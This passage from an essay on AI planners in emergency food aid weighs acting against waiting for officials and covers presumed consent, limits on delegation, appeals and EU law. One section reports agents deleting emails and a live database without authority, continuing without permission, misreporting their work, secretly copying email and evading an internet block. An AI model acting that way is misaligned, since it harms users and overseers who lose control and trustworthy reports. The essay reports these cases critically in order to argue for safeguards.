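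In an emergency, waiting also does harm. Suppose a plan has an 80 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 300 units of harm. The expected value of acting at once is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 units. An official who never made mistakes would approve the plan if it would do good and block it if it would do harm, so the expected value of waiting for her is 0.8 × 100, or 80 units, before subtracting the harm from the delay. Waiting is better if the delay does less than 60 units of harm.

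Officials make mistakes. If this one is wrong a fifth of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, there is a 64 percent chance that the plan is good and she approves it, and a 4 percent chance that it is bad and she approves it. Waiting for her is worth 0.64 × 100 − 0.04 × 300, or 52, before subtracting the harm from delay, so it is better to wait only if that harm is less than 32. If she is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time, it is better not to wait, even if the delay does no harm.

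| Situation | Act now | Wait | Waiting pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official is never wrong | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| The official is wrong a fifth of the time | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| The official is never wrong, and recalling the trucks would limit the harm to 50 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| The official is never wrong, but the planner thinks the plan is 99 percent sure to be good | 96 | 99 | 3 |

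The last row shows why the planner shouldn't do this calculation itself. If the plan's true chance of being good is 80 percent, waiting is worthwhile for up to 60 units of harm from delay, but an overconfident planner would wait only if the harm were less than 3. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a similar criticism of the off-switch model, that a machine with mistaken beliefs may have no reason to obey the switch. The Malawi model gave 20,594 with no sign that the figure might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It would be safer for officials to set the waiting time for each kind of decision in advance, using past errors instead of the planner's own confidence.

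The off-switch model also assumes that the person will answer. Suppose the official has an even chance of seeing the message before the deadline, and is never wrong when she answers. If silence means "stop", waiting is worth half of 80, or 40. If silence means "go", waiting is worth 40 plus half of 20, or 50, so silence should mean "go". But if the bad outcome were 500 units of harm, acting without an answer would be worth −20 on average, and silence should mean "stop". Using the same rule for silence with every plan will therefore be wrong for some of them.

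### The unconscious patient

Doctors already have a rule for acting when nobody can answer. They may treat an unconscious patient without asking, on the presumption that she would agree. The details vary by country, but the usual conditions are:

1. The patient can't decide for herself.
2. Waiting until she can would put her life or health at serious risk.
3. Nobody with the authority to speak for her can be reached in time.
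4. The doctor doesn't know of any refusal.
5. The treatment is in her interest and goes no further than the emergency requires.

Courts have enforced the last two against doctors who meant well. In *Malette v. Shulman*, a Canadian case from 1990, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing it. The transfusion may have saved her life, but the court upheld damages against him. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found growths that could have made another pregnancy dangerous, so he tied the woman's tubes while she was under anaesthetic. He lost because the danger was not immediate and he could have waited to ask her.

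Some food decisions are similar to these cases. Suppose a truck carrying 200 rations of bread for district B reaches a bridge that the river has washed away. The phones are down, the bread won't keep, and district A is nearby. If the planner sends the truck to A, people in B lose nothing, because the bread couldn't have reached them in time. The director and most people in B would almost certainly agree with the decision.

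Now suppose that the road to B is open, but reports of deaths come in from C, and the planner redirects the truck there. People in C would consent, but people in B would not. In medicine, the patient who bears the risk of a treatment is also the person it is meant to help. When a planner divides food among thousands of people, it often helps some by taking from others, and it can't presume that those who lose food agree.

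The planner might instead presume the director's consent. If she has written down that the worst-off come first, the planner has some basis for turning the truck around. Otherwise it would only be guessing at her priorities, in the kind of decision where reasonable officials differ most. After a train crash, doctors use a triage protocol to choose whom to treat first, rather than presuming that the people left waiting would agree. A food agency would likewise do better to decide in advance which district may lose food to another, and how much.

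### Agents that exceeded their authority

Limits help only if the planner keeps to them. During 2026, several AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) did things their users had not authorised. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of test runs. That figure depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often a food planner would exceed its authority.

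The same article reports that in February, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the software seems to have dropped the instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's memory, and the agent began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A planner could lose an instruction in the same way during a disaster, when hundreds of field reports arrive at once.

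In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its login details. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and, without being asked, used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent could do this only because the key was within its reach and allowed deletion without anyone's approval.

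These problems affected the most advanced models too. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up when a task became hard, but that a more persistent model might also be more likely to do things it had no permission to do. The same trade-off applies to an emergency planner, because an agency wants it to find another way when a road is closed, but not to take another district's trucks.

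OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An official out of contact for two days would depend on the planner's own report to learn what it had done and what had gone wrong.

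On 18 November OpenAI also disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

None of these agents was dividing food, and some of the incidents took place in tests. A planner like Optimus couldn't fail this way, because it only produces a plan for people to carry out. The risk arises when an agency connects a language model to its payment or dispatch system. The agency should then put the limits in those systems as well as in the model's instructions. A payment system that rejects transfers above $5,000 will still reject them after the model has lost the instruction.

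### Limits on amount, time and what can't be undone

If a cap lets the planner carry out only a tenth of the earlier plan, the possible good, the possible harm and the loss from delay all shrink to about a tenth, so the comparison between acting and waiting stays the same. But the worst outcome falls from 300 units of harm to 30, which makes a cap most useful when the estimates behind the decision may be wrong. The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each decision. A planner that may move 200 units of money at a time, with no overall limit, could spend the three districts' whole 6,000-unit budget in thirty steps.

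The planner's authority to act alone could end when an official is back in contact, or after 48 hours if nobody is, much as a doctor's authority to presume consent ends when the patient wakes up. After that, the planner could only continue deliveries that people had already approved. Officials also need to know how long it takes to stop the planner, because a food truck could reach the wrong district before they do. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around a block on internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint, the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

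Whether a step can be reversed often matters more than how large it is. In the table, being able to recall the trucks raised the value of acting at once from 20 to 70, because it limited the harm from a bad plan. A planner acting alone should prefer steps that people can reverse, such as loading trucks, moving stock to a warehouse that serves two districts, or holding a delivery at a junction. It should not strike families off a register or delete their records, since both can probably wait for an official.

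Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example if children in C die while the planner holds the trucks at the junction. An agency could prepare for this by setting aside a small reserve that it hasn't promised to any district, and letting the planner send it wherever people are in immediate danger. If the planner made a mistake, the agency would waste part of the reserve, but no district would lose food it was expecting.

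## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how is it put right?

A family wrongly left out by an AI planner gets its food back only if it learns of the decision, finds out the reason, and reaches someone who can change it, all before its own stocks run out. European law addresses the first three steps, but most of the duties don't start until December 2027, and they will cover little of the world's food aid. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame when software makes the mistake, but even if no one is, someone can still owe the family an explanation and a ration.

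### One family's way back onto the list

Suppose Amina, who has four children and ten days of flour left, looks like her sister Halima. Software that checks a register for duplicates wrongly matches their photos, a hurried clerk confirms the match, and the agency deletes Amina's record.

If the system deletes a woman's record without telling her, she finds out at the front of the queue on distribution day. The system should give notice before any removal takes effect, both by phone and on a list of registration numbers at the distribution point, since she may not have a phone. The agency can't notify a family that never managed to register, so its complaints desk has to accept people without a registration number. If a planner allocates nothing to a district, it makes no decision about any individual family there, so nobody gets a notice unless officials announce that the district will receive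 nothing.

Amina can contest a refusal more easily if she is told the reason for it. If the message says "You appear to have registered twice, on 3 March and 9 March" instead of "You are not on the list", she knows to come back with her sister to show that they are two people. To give that reason, the system has to keep both records, the match score and the name of the clerk. Staff who use outside tools without recording it leave no such information. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) describes a child-protection caseworker in Victoria, Australia, who used ChatGPT to draft a court report that played down the risks to the child. Investigators found that the caseworker might have used ChatGPT in up to 100 cases in a year.

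Some accurate reasons for a decision are useless to the person who receives them. If a model based on phone records had rejected Amina because she made few calls at night, knowing this wouldn't help her prove that she was hungry. The system should let her contest a score with other evidence, such as a home visit.

She then needs someone with the power to restore her record. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, argue that agencies should not use AI to determine access to aid unless people can appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the result. They add that reviewers need to understand the local context and the system's limits, and to see records of its inputs and outputs. Amina's reviewer should also be someone other than the clerk who confirmed the match, and should compare the two women in person rather than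 rely on the same two photos.

Software can help people reach someone who can correct a wrong decision, or it can get in the way. The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), an opinion article, describes two Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Razia had wrongly lost her place on a food register. A chatbot passed her case to a human decision-maker, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, who was elderly and couldn't update a biometric record, lost aid and couldn't reach anyone. The article gives no source for either story, so they illustrate the two outcomes but don't show how common each is.

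Software that sorts complaints may also miss the most serious ones. In an ongoing evaluation by Vinck and Pham, language models did reasonably well with needs that people stated directly, such as hunger, and worse where fear, stigma or culture shaped what people said. The software would probably send "We have no food" to the right staff, but it might miss a hint that a guard demands favours for a place in the queue.

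#### Food while the appeal is open

A correct decision after 30 days is too late for a family with ten days of flour, so the agency could feed families while it reviews their appeals. Suppose 100 families appeal and 25 of them are right. If each review takes 30 days, the agency needs 100 monthly rations to feed them all, or four for each wrongly excluded family. With ten-day reviews, it needs about 33 rations, or 1.3 for each wrongly excluded family. The approval rate in Telangana's court-ordered check was 7.5 percent. At that rate, the agency would feed about 13 families for each one that won its appeal, though many of the others might be hungry too.

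Restoring Amina's record also changes nothing for any other pair of sisters. After even one successful appeal, staff should search for other removals based on a similar score.

A small number of complaints doesn't show that an agency's list is right. In Telangana, most of the affected families never applied for the recheck. More useful figures would be the share of appeals that succeed and the number of days until those families receive food.

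### What European law requires

Now suppose that Amina lives in an EU country and the agency is its welfare office. The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5 of the list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes two kinds that matter here:

- Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
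- Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency first responders or set priorities among them, and triage emergency patients.

In May 2026, the European Commission published its reading of the list in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Its examples of high-risk systems include one that ranks applicants for income support when resources are limited, and another that only flags applications for a human to investigate, which can still delay or stop a payment. The draft also classifies a system that recommends where to send wildfire crews as high-risk, but not one that forecasts floods.

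The software that removed Amina would probably fall under point 5(a). A planner that gave district C nothing might not, because it doesn't evaluate any individual's eligibility, and food trucks aren't obviously "emergency first response services". The law could therefore regulate software that drops one family more strictly than software that drops 2,000 people.

Here is what EU law offers at each step:

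| What Amina needs | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| To learn of the decision | AI Act, Article 26: users of a high-risk system must tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| A reason | AI Act, Article 86: an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Someone who can change it | AI Act, Article 14: the people overseeing the system must be able to override it | 2 December 2027 |
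| Someone who can change it | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22: limits on fully automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Food in time | GDPR, Article 12: a reply to requests under the GDPR within a month, which the office can extend by two | May 2018 |

#### Human oversight

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The text does not require a person to review every decision, and it gives Amina no right to make anyone use the override.

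For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule would have helped Amina, but it doesn't cover her case, because "remote" systems identify people without their active involvement and she posed for her photo.

Warning a clerk about over-reliance doesn't give him time to look at the photos, and the same weakness undermines human review elsewhere. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. TechDispatch (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists among the mistaken assumptions about oversight that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with competence, training,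 authority and support.

#### The delay

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A welfare office that installs matching software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could have almost three years to comply.

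artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant adverse decision about them on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the decision. The amending law did not postpone this article, but it did postpone the section that defines "high-risk", so it is unclear whether Amina could use the right before December 2027.

#### Fully automated decisions

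Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

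Article 22 may not cover Amina's match, because a clerk confirmed it and the article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, helps her somewhat. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, Article 22 might still apply when a clerk approves every match in a few seconds.

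Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that a Commission proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new law, the present Article 22 applies.

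### Why most food aid escapes

If Amina lives in Somalia, whether the AI Act applies to her case depends on who runs the register. The Act covers organisations located in the EU that use AI, and organisations elsewhere if someone uses the output in the EU, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It does not cover a Somali ministry or a charity based in Nairobi.

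WFP is a less obvious case because it is based in Rome. The Act exempts international organisations only for cooperation on law enforcement and justice, so its wording doesn't clearly exclude the agency. But even if the duties applied, a court could hardly enforce them, because the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity.

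The treaty also requires the UN to provide a way of settling private claims, but claimants can't enforce this. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because of the UN's immunity. The UN secretary-general apologised in 2016.

Immunity protects an agency's independence. Without it, a government that wanted food for its own supporters could have its courts seize a warehouse or jail a country director. But immunity is not evidence that a particular decision was right. Because no court can order the agency to correct a mistake, it has all the more reason to set up an independent appeals process.

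Most charities and contractors have no such immunity, but a family still needs a law that covers them and a working court. The International Committee of the Red Cross briefing paper *Humanitarian Principles and Ethical Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that neither the GDPR nor many national data laws apply to all aid organisations everywhere, and that no single authority regulates the sector's use of data. If a contractor supplied the matching software, its contract is with the agency, so it may owe Amina nothing. Nhando recommends contracts that require vendors to announce important product changes and disclose the other companies in their AI supply chain. It would also help if the contracts gave access to any records an appeal needs.

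### What the agencies have promised

Under the UN system's 2022 principles for the ethical use of AI, UN organisations should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and should assign responsibility for AI-based decisions to people or legal entities. The rule on life-and-death decisions seems to cover removing a family from a food list in a famine. WFP's AI strategy for 2025–2027 and its principle that AI should not replace the human element are commitments the agency made to itself. According to Vinck and Pham, the AI policy of the International Committee of the Red Cross requires precaution, explainability and accountability, among other things.

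The inter-agency guidance is mostly about data. The briefing paper lists the Red Cross committee's data protection handbook and two sets of guidelines on data responsibility, one from a committee of the main relief organisations and one from the UN's humanitarian office. These can limit what an agency collects about Amina and how it stores her photo, but they don't put her back on the list.

Checks are mostly internal. WFP has its own inspector general, and its auditors report to the governments on its board. Charities can invite outside auditors to test them against the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code that includes a commitment to deal with complaints. None of these bodies acts as a court of appeal for families. Many organisations also have no AI policy to check. Nhando cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, in which 93 percent had used AI tools but only 22 percent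 worked for organisations with a formal AI policy. She wants donors to make such policies a condition of funding and to pay for them. This may be the most realistic form of enforcement, because agencies need donors' money even when they can ignore a court.

### Is anybody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. In outline:

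1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control it well enough.
2. Neither the maker nor the user can fully predict or control a machine that learns.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

Few of the documented failures fit the second premise. Officials in Jharkhand wrote the rule that cut deliveries, and a committee at Stanford wrote the points formula. Both could have foreseen the results. A language model that dropped a district for reasons nobody could reconstruct would fit better.

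Even if the official in charge couldn't predict what the AI planner would do, she could know this, and she controlled whether to delegate, what limits to set and who would check its plans. She is responsible for the result in the same way as an official who sends out a driver she has never tested is responsible for a crash, even though she couldn't have predicted where it would happen.

A country director can be answerable for a wrong decision even when she is not to blame for it. Suppose she tested the software, set limits and staffed the complaints desk, and the software still failed in a way no expert had foreseen. Blaming her seems unfair, as defenders of the responsibility gap can point out, but blame is only one part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate culpability from the duty to account for what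 happened and the duty to prevent harm. A surgeon whose patient dies despite faultless care still owes the family an explanation, and the director likewise owes one to Amina.

In a large agency, the more common danger is that the wrong person gets blamed. Suppose a donor paid for the software, headquarters chose it, a contractor set the cut-off, and a clerk clicked "confirm". Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in the clerk's position to the part of a car that crumples to protect the rest, because they take the blame when a system fails even though they had little control over it. If the clerk had four hundred matches to check that morning, whoever gave him that workload is more responsible for the mistake than he is.

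Danaher objects to rule by algorithm but sees some value in responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that when every option wrongs somebody, choosing is a heavy moral and psychological burden, and that handing the choice to a machine can sometimes be a reasonable way to relieve people of it. The National's article argues the opposite, that rationing should stay hard for humans to bear. Danaher's argument is strongest when two villages have equal claims and a coin flip would do as well. It doesn't apply to Amina, because her removal was a mistake, not a tragic choice.

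She can get her food before this argument is settled. Many countries compensate injured workers without first asking whether the employer was negligent. An agency could likewise restore a wrongly excluded family's ration and make up what they missed, then work out whether the fault lay with the contractor's cut-off, the clerk or his workload.
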